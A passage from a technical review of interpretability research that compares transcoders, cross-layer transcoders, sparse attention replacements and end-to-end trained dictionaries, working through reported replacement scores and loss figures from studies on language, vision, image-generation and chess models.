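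$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Token embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path to the output starts at one or the other. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the embeddings. These paths reach the output either directly or through features alone.

The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of a node's input that does not come directly from an error node, averaged across nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

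Suppose a word in the prompt activates feature 1, which activates feature 2, which determines the output. At each of the three steps, 20 percent of the input comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, because every node gets 80 percent of its input from known sources. The replacement score is only $0.8^3 = 0.51$, because it counts only the influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt, and 20 percent of the remaining influence is lost to error nodes at each step.

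By the same reasoning, if errors supplied the same share of the input at every node and every path had the average length, the replacement score would equal the completeness score raised to the power of that length. This estimate is close to the reported scores.

| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Average path length | Predicted replacement score | Reported replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
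| CLT | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

*Scores and path lengths from Ameisen and colleagues. The predicted scores are calculated from them.*

This calculation is rough, because Ameisen and colleagues list the path lengths beside the graphs for one example prompt and the scores beside the graphs for another, so the figures may not be averages over many prompts. Still, the close fit suggests why the CLT does much better on the replacement score but barely better on completeness. Errors supply about as much of the input at each step in a PLT graph as in a CLT graph, but the PLT graph has more steps at which they can enter. If the PLTs had the same completeness but the CLT's path length, their predicted replacement score would be 0.56, which closes most of the gap.

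Even in the CLT graph, 39 percent of the influence on the output starts in error nodes. These scores are for full graphs, which can have millions of edges. To simplify them, researchers remove the least influential nodes and count their contributions as errors. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20 percent. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

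### A replication by several laboratories

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode retested many of these design choices, mostly using GPT-2 Small and 260 selected prompts. They gave the PLTs four times as many features as the CLTs so that both had roughly the same number of weights.

CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs at the same sparsity, including in Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model, though the team described PLTs as "not dramatically worse". The choice between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK made little difference once the team tuned each one.

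They had hoped that skip transcoders, which have a direct linear path from input to output, would provide the benefits of CLTs with fewer resources. In a series of them, a feature's output at one layer passes through the linear paths of later layers, so the feature in effect writes to those layers too. Skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but on GPT-2 their replacement scores were generally no better, and often worse. On Llama, the lower error led to a net advantage, but a smaller one than that of CLTs.

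Reconstruction error and the replacement score can disagree because the linear path carries everything in the residual stream, including what earlier transcoders failed to explain. Suppose the path supplies a tenth of an MLP's output, and half of what it carries began as errors in earlier layers. The whole tenth counts as explained in the reconstruction error, but only half of it counts in the replacement score, which is calculated by tracing influence back to its source. A lower reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that one design explains more than another, although the two measures were closely related within any one design.

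Lindsey and colleagues do not know why cross-layer connections help. One hypothesis is that each MLP is partly linear and that the connections capture how earlier features pass through the linear part. If so, skip transcoders should have done about as well, but on GPT-2 they didn't. Shorter paths are a simpler explanation for the replacement score, but they do not explain why the CLT also did better in the full replacement model.

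The GPT-2 skip PLTs with a KL divergence of 0.33 had a replacement score of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the CLT in the 18-layer model. The higher score does not show that they are better dictionaries, because GPT-2 has fewer layers, the prompts were different, and these transcoders left 23 percent of the variance unexplained. Replacement scores are useful for comparing dictionaries on the same model and prompts, but not across studies. The team also reported that in many cases they could not trace the important circuits at all because there were too many error nodes.

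### Vision transformers

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) repeated the full replacement test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its image half is a 12-layer transformer that treats each patch of a picture as a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the model classifies the picture by comparing this token's final value with the text of each possible label.

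The team trained transcoders on the original model's activations, with 128 active features per token at each layer. They then replaced either the last few MLPs or all 12 with these transcoders and let errors propagate to later layers.

| Layers replaced | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Last 2 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Last 5 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Last 9 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| All 12 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

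*Percentage of ImageNet-100 pictures classified correctly by CLIP ViT-B/32, with MLPs replaced at every token. Figures from Chatzoudis and colleagues.*

Replacing the last five MLPs did almost no harm, but extending the replacement to the early layers lowered performance by 10 to 12 percentage points. This is probably both because errors in early layers pass through more layers before reaching the output and because starting earlier replaces more MLPs. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, because every range ended at the last layer. Replacing only the first five MLPs would help separate them.

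The damage also depended on the model and the kind of CLT. On ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP with smaller patches, replacing every MLP with the best CLT lowered the score on the same pictures by only 1.2 points, from 84.3 to 83.1 percent. The reconstructions were also more accurate for this model. Another kind of CLT, which ranked features by absolute value and so allowed negative activations, lost 13.6 points.

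When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs only at the class token, accuracy stayed close to the original even with all 12 layers replaced. They suggest that the class token draws on features from many layers, so an error at any one of them matters less. A simpler reason may be that most of the network was still running as before. The patches kept their original MLPs, so the class token could still collect accurate information from them through attention at every layer.

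The CLT did slightly worse than the PLTs when the team replaced every layer at every token, and the same was true on two other sets of pictures. This is the reverse of the result in the 18-layer language model. A CLT could plausibly do better or worse than PLTs. If a feature reads the stream at layer 1 and writes to layer 10, its encoder reads an almost unaltered stream, so its contribution at layer 10 is less exposed to earlier errors than that of an encoder at layer 10, which reads a stream containing nine layers of errors. But if an encoder at layer 4 responds wrongly to an altered stream, a CLT writes the mistake into every later layer. Which effect is larger may depend on how much the CLT relies on early features. For the patches, most of each layer's reconstruction came from features at the same layer, which would leave the CLT with little of its advantage.

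Classification accuracy can also stay the same when the internal representation changes a good deal, because an image counts as correctly classified as long as the right label scores highest.

### Image generation

Mazur and colleagues tested joint replacement in FLUX.1[schnell], again without adding errors back. They replaced the 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks, two per block, with transcoders of 49,152 features each. They left the 44 MLPs in later blocks in place, so they replaced fewer than half of the model's MLPs.

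The original and the altered model each generated images for 512 prompts. The average cosine similarity between their results was 0.78, measured in the compressed form that the model produces before a decoder turns it into pixels. For two vectors of equal length, this means that the squared length of their difference is 43 percent of the squared length of either one. The normalized squared errors of the separate transcoders ranged from 4 to 30 percent for the image MLPs and from 0.1 to 1.1 percent for the text MLPs. The final difference was therefore larger than the error of any single transcoder, which is unsurprising after 16 blocks and four passes through the model.

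In the ten pairs of images that Mazur and colleagues show, the altered model kept the composition, object positions and style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. They conclude that the transcoders are accurate enough for studying circuits. That may be right for broad questions, such as why a stop sign comes out red when the prompt asks for white. The conclusion is less convincing for fine detail, and it doesn't cover the blocks that kept their MLPs.

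The graphs suggest a similar limit. For target features in the image part of the model, features accounted for 46 percent of the input and error nodes for 30 percent. That 30 percent includes contributions from features that the tracing procedure did not follow further back. For targets in the text part, features accounted for 84 percent of the input.

### Why one study reports 98.7 percent agreement

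Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure for language models in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. They used PLTs at every layer and measured how often the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token. The two agreed 98.7 percent of the time for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 97.3 percent for those with 4 and 8 billion, and 98.7 percent for the one with 14 billion.

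The test probably kept the error terms. Mao and colleagues do not say so where they report the agreement, but they later define their local replacement model as one in which each MLP becomes a transcoder plus an error term for the specific input. The small remaining differences are also consistent with this, since the average KL divergence was 0.0004 for the smallest model and at most 0.0026 for the others, more than a hundred times smaller than the 0.33 in GPT-2. With error terms, the match should be exact apart from rounding, and the team ran its models in 16-bit precision, which rounds heavily.

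If the error terms were included, the 98.7 percent figure doesn't measure the quality of the transcoders. Mao and colleagues found features that control whether the 0.6-billion-parameter model adds, updates or deletes a stored fact, but none with a detectable effect on extracting facts or answering from them. They cite the figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. But a local replacement model would agree just as well if the transcoders had entirely missed the features for extraction and answering.

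Even if Mao and colleagues left out the error terms, their 98.7 percent could not be compared with the 50 percent that Ameisen and colleagues reported. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so their figure corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. Each prompt ended with the opening of a structured answer, and they checked only the next token. In one task, the instructions limited that token to one of four options, which were add, update, delete and do nothing. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and removed tokens that were easy for the model to predict. The two studies also used different models and types of transcoder.

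A direct comparison would require running the Qwen-3 transcoders on ordinary text without error terms and with the same confidence filter. Until then, the 50 percent figure is the more informative of the two, because the replacement model in that test computed every MLP output from its own features.

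## Can attention be replaced by sparse features as well?

Ameisen and colleagues replaced only the MLPs in the model that reached 50 percent agreement, and left the original attention layers running. The tests on CLIP and FLUX.1[schnell] also replaced only the MLPs. Even perfect agreement in such a test would leave the attention layers unexplained, and these layers move all information between tokens.

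Sparse replacements for attention now exist too, and they reconstruct single layers moderately well. However, they simplify the information that attention moves much more than they simplify the calculation of where that information comes from. No one appears to have published a test that replaces every attention layer and every MLP of a full-sized model at once.

### What attention moves, and where from

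For one attention head, let $r_i$ be the residual stream at the position that receives information and $r_j$ the stream at a position that might supply it. Leaving out normalization, the head computes

$$s_{ij} = r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, r_j.$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well positions $i$ and $j$ match. Softmax turns the scores for all available positions into the attention pattern $A_{ij}$, whose weights add up to 1. The head's output is $o_i$. The query-key (QK) path, which uses $W_{QK}$, determines where information comes from, and the output-value (OV) path, which uses $W_{OV}$, determines what information moves.

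The OV path is easy to trace when the attention pattern is fixed. If a feature with direction $d_b$ is active at position $j$ with strength $g_b$, the head adds $A_{ij}\, g_b\, W_{OV}\, d_b$ to the residual stream at position $i$, with one such term for each active feature. The local replacement model freezes the attention patterns for this reason, so its graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended to those tokens.

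The QK path multiplies two streams together. If the features at $i$ have strengths $f_a$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\, \left(d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b\right) + \text{terms from biases and errors}.$$

A feature at one position mostly matters in combination with a feature at the other position. With 100 active features at each position, the sum over feature pairs has 10,000 terms for just one head and one pair of positions. Doubling the number of active features at each position quadruples the number of terms.

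Reconstruction errors also multiply. Suppose the head compares one direction at $i$ with one at $j$, each stream has a value of 5 along its direction, and features account for 4 of each. The score is 5 × 5 = 25, but pairs of features account for only 4 × 4 = 16 of it, so dictionaries that capture 80 percent on each side explain 64 percent of the score.

Explaining an attention score doesn't explain the attention pattern, because the softmax weights depend on how each position's score compares with the others. Two positions with scores of 3 and 1 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and adding 5 to both scores changes neither weight. A pair of features can therefore contribute a lot to one position's score without affecting where the information comes from, if it adds the same amount to every other position's score.

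### Two answers that a frozen pattern cannot explain

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". In the graph, "Sally" features at the earlier token connect directly to the output. This shows that the model copied the name, which could be guessed from the output, but not why it copied from that token. Research on small models had already described induction heads, which attend to a token because the token before it matches the current one. Here, the token before "Sally" is "Aunt", which matches the last token of the prompt. That match happens in the QK path, so the graph leaves it out.

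Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The graph traced this answer to features for the letter B and for text that follows "(b)", but did not show the key step of how the model picked out 1945. The team found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features played a crucial role, but the team could only guess how they influenced attention.

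A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues returned to both prompts in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, found the heads responsible for each connection in the graph, and split those heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

The heads that copied "Sally" at the final "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had given the "Sally" token its aunt-or-uncle feature by matching first names with the titles before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." When the team removed this feature from the "Sally" token only in the QK paths of the heads involved, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

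In the multiple-choice question, the important heads gave high scores to tokens with "correct answer" features. They did this to some extent in any context, but more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Moving the "correct answer" features from option B to another option confirmed the mechanism. The team could not fully explain where those features came from, because error nodes hid the contributions from other tokens.

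In another case, the QK path provided nearly all of the explanation. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. For both questions, the features leading to the answer received strong inputs from features on "banana", and differences in those inputs did not explain why the answers differed. The inputs came through different heads, with one group having high attention scores when the color matched the fruit and another when it did not. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

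Kamath and colleagues tried a sparse replacement for attention layers and SAEs on attention outputs, but both accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. They used residual-stream SAEs instead. The drawback is that connections through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Low-rank sparse attention

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes preliminary results from several earlier attempts at Anthropic. The team first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an original attention layer. Some of the new layer's heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve the problems they had training it.

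Multitoken transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns and learn a mixture of those patterns for each feature. Restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error. This supports the hypothesis of attention superposition, in which a single attention behavior is spread over several heads and each head contributes to several behaviors.

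Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) is a replacement layer designed for this problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, give each layer thousands of heads, of which only a few are active at any token. Each head first computes an attention pattern $A^h$ in the usual way. It then reads a single number from every position, by taking the overlap between the stream $x_j$ and a learned vector $w_v^h$, and adds these numbers up using the pattern as weights:

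$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, (w_v^h \cdot x_j).$$

TopK then keeps the $K$ heads with the largest values of $z_i^h$, and each adds its own learned direction, scaled by its $z_i^h$. As with a transcoder, training fits the result to the original layer's output.

For example, if a head gives three positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and reads values of 4, 1 and 0 from them, its activation is 2.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 3. Each term is one position's contribution. A Lorsa head resembles a transcoder feature, except that its input can come from several tokens.

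| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |

*Set-up of the Lorsa layers in He and colleagues. Each has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.*

The QK path remains dense. Lorsa heads share their QK weights in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and their queries and keys have as many dimensions as those of the original heads. He et al. tried smaller queries and keys, but performance dropped significantly. They acknowledge that a group of Lorsa heads with shared QK weights is almost identical to an original head, except that what it moves is sparse.

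Jermyn and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they tried to reconstruct attention patterns from matched features. Each query feature could interact with only one key feature, which avoids quadratic growth in the number of pairs. But one-dimensional features reproduced the patterns accurately only when too many of them were active, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Both results suggest that a match between two positions often depends on many dimensions at once. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by splitting the QK space into interpretable components that can each have several dimensions.

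The information Lorsa heads move is about as interpretable as SAE features. In 24 automated comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three, with no clear difference in the rest. In Llama, He and colleagues found heads that identify the numbers in "36+62=" by combining rough descriptions. For the first number, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and a third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

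Lorsa also had many dead parameters. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, since attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available space. Starting the weights inside that part sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

### Complete replacement models

When Lindsey and colleagues reviewed circuit tracing in 2025, no one had yet reproduced Anthropic's attention tracing on an open model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a public tool for tracing attention in Qwen3-1.7B (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The tool uses "complete replacement models", which combine Lorsa layers with transcoders and come from OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa.

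Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the graphs, in which Lorsa heads appear as nodes next to the transcoder features. For each Lorsa node, the tool lists the pairs of features that contribute most to its attention score, and the individual features whose pairs contribute most in total. With 100 active features at each position, adding up the pairs shortens the list from 10,000 entries to 200.

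The shorter list can leave out which features work together. Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt's name to "Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary". The important heads matched "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and separately matched aunt-name features at the two positions. The other two pairings contributed little. A list of the four features would look the same if the heads had responded to all four combinations.

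Neither description of the tool gives the reconstruction quality or the share of influence that starts in error nodes, so it is unclear whether adding Lorsa raises or lowers that share. It may rise, because the original attention layers, with their patterns frozen, pass influence along without adding errors, while each Lorsa layer adds its own. If errors supply 20 percent of the input at every step, adding two Lorsa nodes to a three-step path lowers the traceable influence from 51 to 33 percent. The graph would explain more kinds of computation but have a lower replacement score, so comparing its score with that of a transcoder-only graph would be misleading.

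### A chess model with both kinds of layer replaced

The most detailed figures come from a chess model. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They trained a transcoder for every MLP and a Lorsa layer for every attention block. Each transcoder and Lorsa layer has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active per square.

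For every replacement, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times that of the original output, and the explained variance was above 0.6. Explained variance was lower for attention in the middle layers, which the team attributes to information moving in more complex ways there.

An error 0.3 times as long as the output has only 9 percent of its squared length, which sounds better than an explained variance near 0.6. The two figures can differ this much because explained variance leaves out the average output, which a replacement can reproduce with a constant vector and no features. Suppose the outputs have an average squared length of 100, of which 75 comes from a part that never changes. An error with a squared length of 9 is then 36 percent of the 25 that varies, and the explained variance is 0.64. The better-sounding figure may therefore be a poor measure of how well the features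 work. At an explained variance near 0.6, the replacement for a single module misses almost 40 percent of the variation in its output.

Some of the features still have clear effects. In one position, White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3, and the model gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent. Three Lorsa features in different layers carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability to 23.4 percent. Subtracting twice the features' contributions lowered it to 0.7 percent, but this is weaker evidence because it reverses the contributions instead of removing them.

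Another Lorsa feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. When the team copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 percent. This is the effect we would expect from the feature's label.

Lin and colleagues made all of these interventions in the original network, changing the stream along a feature's direction and letting the original layers compute the rest. They measured reconstruction separately for each module, and appear not to have run all 30 replacements together. The high-quality play therefore came from the original model, and it is unknown how well a version built entirely from the sparse layers would play.

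The separate measurements cannot predict this, partly because of the softmax. If a head's scores for two squares are 10 and 9, the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. An upstream error that lowers the first score by 10 percent makes the weights equal, and a slightly larger error gives the wrong square more weight. Later layers would then receive information about a different piece, even if the Lorsa layer worked exactly as it did in training.

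## Does training the replacement on the model's output close the gap?

Replacements trained on the model's output raise the loss less than those trained to copy each layer. However, part of this improvement can come from errors that cancel one another, and that part may disappear when the encoders receive different inputs.

Most of the dictionaries discussed so far learned to reproduce activations. Their training loss depends on the size of the error, regardless of how that error affects later layers. End-to-end training instead measures the error at the model's output. The researcher inserts the sparse network, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts the sparse network to bring the final predictions closer to the original model's.

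In the earlier toy example, the reconstruction (3, 1, 1, 1) of the activation (3.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8) had a squared error of 0.08 but erased the input to a later neuron, which was the third coordinate minus the fourth. The reconstruction (2, 1, 1.2, 0.8) has a squared error of 1.0 but preserves that input. Ordinary training favors the first reconstruction because its squared error is less than a twelfth as large. But if later layers don't use the first coordinate, the second reconstruction leaves the model's output unchanged, so end-to-end training favors it.

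### End-to-end autoencoders

In 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs this way on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, one layer at a time. They kept the language model's weights fixed and minimized

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y,\, y) + \phi\,\lVert f \rVert_1,$$

where $y$ is the original model's prediction, $\hat y$ is its prediction with the SAE in place, and $f$ holds the feature activations. The second term keeps the activations sparse. Nothing in this loss requires the SAE to reproduce its input.

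With the same number of active features (L0), the end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45 percent of the increase in the model's loss that ordinary SAEs did. They also reached a given loss with far fewer active features.

| Training objective | L0 | Features in use | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

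*Three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with similar loss increases, from Braun and colleagues.*

Training on the model's output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs. The extra compute does not explain the gain, because ordinary SAEs did not noticeably improve with a larger dictionary or twice as much data.

Braun and colleagues worried that an end-to-end SAE might reach the right output through a different computation from the original model's, for instance by learning a feature that exploits an operation in a later layer that the original model never uses to produce that output. Their measurements supported this concern. The end-to-end SAE and the ordinary SAE raised the loss by the same amount, but the end-to-end SAE left the activations at every later layer much further from the original ones. Training with a different random seed also produced quite different features,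 so nearly the same predictions can come from many different sets of features.

To discourage new routes, the team added a penalty on errors in the later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the SAE can still drop information that no later layer uses.

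This version kept most of the gain in efficiency. In the later layers its errors were almost the same as the ordinary SAE's, and it learned similar features when trained from different seeds. Its features were at least as interpretable on an automated test. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the new routes. A test on subject-verb agreement was inconclusive, and all of these experiments replaced only one layer at a time.

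### A short finetune at the end

Full end-to-end training is expensive because each step runs both the original and the altered model and then computes gradients through the later layers. It also prevents researchers from shuffling activations from different texts or reusing stored ones. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of this cost is avoidable. Karvonen trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual and changed the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10 percent of a typical training run:

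$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\left(\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right).$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch so that both terms have the same size. If the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 500.

This short finetune reduced the loss increase by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time, but did worse with 20.

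*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* got similar gains by leaving the SAE fixed and making small changes to the language model around it. Karvonen also tried adding a small linear map or a small MLP after the SAE, which gave about 60 percent of the finetune's improvement. Adding either one after the finetune helped very little, so the additions and the finetune seem to fix much the same error. A rank-two adjustment to the SAE's weights, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, gave more than half of the improvement.

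Karvonen concludes that ordinary training produces useful features but leaves a simple error that many methods can correct. This is encouraging for the features, but at least half of the loss increase remained after finetuning, which suggests a limit.

Finetuning on KL alone gave almost the same prediction loss as the mixed objective but a much larger squared reconstruction error. SAEs with full end-to-end training scored notably worse than the others on several *SAEBench* tests, including one that checks whether researchers can change one attribute of a city, such as its location, without changing another, such as its language. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs may have learned fundamentally different features. These features might even be closer to what the model uses, since the tests give higher scores to features that are easy to interpret and separate.

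Another problem with repairs that change the language model is that the researcher is then explaining a different model. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* trains the model and its SAEs together. A reader of that post asked whether an SAE trained alongside the model would seem more interpretable than it was. The same question applies when researchers train many sparse replacements together, because each can adapt to the others.

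### Training for one protocol and testing with another

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran a controlled test of joint end-to-end training. They replaced all four MLPs in a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model with transcoders and left attention running. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats.

The team trained separate sets of transcoders, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer, to match the model's final predictions. It trained some sets with clean inputs and others with propagating errors, then tested every set under both protocols and with only one layer replaced.

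| Training protocol | Test with clean inputs | Test with propagating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 (*k* = 32), 0.23 (*k* = 16) | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Propagating errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

*Loss increase in nats with all four MLPs replaced by end-to-end PLTs, from Bushnaq and colleagues. Ranges cover different numbers of active features.*

When the protocols matched, the transcoders preserved the predictions fairly well. A loss increase of 0.18 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 16 percent, and one of 0.32 nats by 27 percent. When the same clean-input transcoders received an altered stream, the probability fell to between 3 and 6 percent of its original value. The smallest loss increase in that case, 2.9 nats, is about 13 times the matched result at *k* = 16 and 16 times the one at *k* = 32.

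In the more surprising reverse mismatch, transcoders trained on altered streams did at least five times worse than the best matched result when given the original, accurate streams. CLTs failed in the same way under both mismatches.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the later transcoders had learned to compensate for the systematic errors of the earlier ones, in addition to learning what their own MLPs do.

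For example, suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 4, the first MLP adds 4, and the second MLP adds whatever number it reads. The original stream then goes from 4 to 8 to 16. If the first transcoder adds only 2, the second has to add 10 to bring the total back to 16. With clean inputs, it reads 8, so it has to add 1.25 times what it reads. With propagating errors, it reads 6, so it has to add 1.67 times what it reads.

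Each version reaches 16 under the protocol it was trained with. Under the other version's protocol, the first ends at 13.5 and the second at 19.3. Neither has learned the second MLP's rule, which is to add exactly its input.

Even with clean inputs, which don't contain the first transcoder's error, the second can compensate for that error if it can predict it from the original stream. Engels and colleagues found that a good part of an SAE's error is predictable in this way. If the same holds for transcoders, a later one could correct part of an earlier one's error.

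### Transcoders trained one at a time

The team also trained each PLT separately, again on the model's final predictions but with the other three MLPs left in place. The transcoders therefore could not learn to correct one another's errors.

Replacing one MLP with a separately trained PLT raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats, averaged over the layers. If these increases added up, replacing all four MLPs would raise the loss by 0.52 to 0.76 nats. When the team replaced all four together, the loss rose by 0.56 to 0.99 nats.

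Dictionaries with more active features should do better both alone and together, so the low ends of both ranges plausibly come from the same dictionaries, and likewise the high ends. If so, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 0.04 to 0.23 nats. That sum would account for 77 to 93 percent of the joint loss, and interaction between layers for the rest.

The overinteraction was negative for ordinary SAEs on Pythia's residual stream. Shared errors could explain the change of sign, because transcoders add to the stream while those SAEs overwrite it. Saturation in Pythia could also explain it, as could the differences in models and training objectives.

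Training the replacements jointly, with errors propagating through them, reduces the total increase in loss. The best jointly trained set raised the loss by 0.32 nats, 43 percent less than the 0.56 nats for the best set whose replacements were trained separately.

### Compensation or unfamiliar inputs?

The failures under mismatched protocols don't prove that transcoders compensate for one another. Even without such compensation, an encoder trained only on clean inputs may activate the wrong features on an altered stream, and one trained only on altered streams may fail on a clean one. This explanation is plausible because replacing an early layer of GPT-2 Small increased the reconstruction errors of later, separately trained SAEs.

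The singly trained PLTs help to separate the two explanations, because their encoders were also trained only on the original stream. If the failure came only from inputs unlike those in training, both kinds of transcoder should do about equally badly when errors propagate. But the singly trained ones raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 nats, compared with at least 2.9 for those trained together on clean inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this smaller increase to errors accumulating between layers, which implies that errors could propagate in that test.

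Joint training therefore introduced a weakness that single training did not, and the one-number example suggests why. A first transcoder trained alone has to come closer to the correct value of 4, because no other transcoder is trained to correct its errors. If it adds 3.8 and the second transcoder adds what it reads, the total is 15.6 when errors propagate. This is closer to 16 than the 13.5 from the pair that learned to compensate on clean inputs.

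The matched results also suggest that the jointly trained PLTs compensate for one another's errors. The singly trained PLTs did best when only one layer was replaced, so in that test each jointly trained PLT presumably degrades the model's predictions by at least 0.13 nats, or at least 0.52 nats summed over the four. With clean inputs, however, using all four together degrades predictions by only 0.18 nats at *k* = 32. Every encoder receives the original stream in both tests, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the difference, but errors that cancel could.

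Error amplification could also explain part of the difference. When only the first MLP is replaced, the three original MLPs after it receive the replacement's error in their input and may amplify it. In the clean-input test, the later transcoders receive the original stream instead, so they don't pass that error on. Testing the singly trained PLTs under the clean-input protocol would show how much clean inputs reduce the error.

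Both explanations are probably partly right. Joint training lets an individual transcoder differ more from the MLP it replaces, because the others can compensate. This also makes the residual stream less like the original, so when errors propagate, encoders trained on clean inputs receive inputs even less like the ones they learned from. The results rule out only the simplest version of the alternative, in which unfamiliar inputs cause all the damage and joint training plays no part.

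Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained one at a time can't compensate for one another, but each can still learn new ways to use the original layers. When PLTs were trained with different seeds to reconstruct MLP outputs, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its closest match in another run was 0.81. For PLTs trained one at a time on the final predictions, it was only 0.44. These had no other transcoders to adapt to, so the greater variation between runs must come from training on the final predictions.

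### Better predictions without better tracing

Karvonen expected finetuning to help with replacement models and circuit analysis, where reconstruction errors hide part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a full set of skip per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small. They put all the transcoders in place at once, left out the error terms, and trained on an equally weighted sum of the KL divergence of the final predictions and the reconstruction errors of all layers.

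| | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

*Figures from Lindsey and colleagues.*

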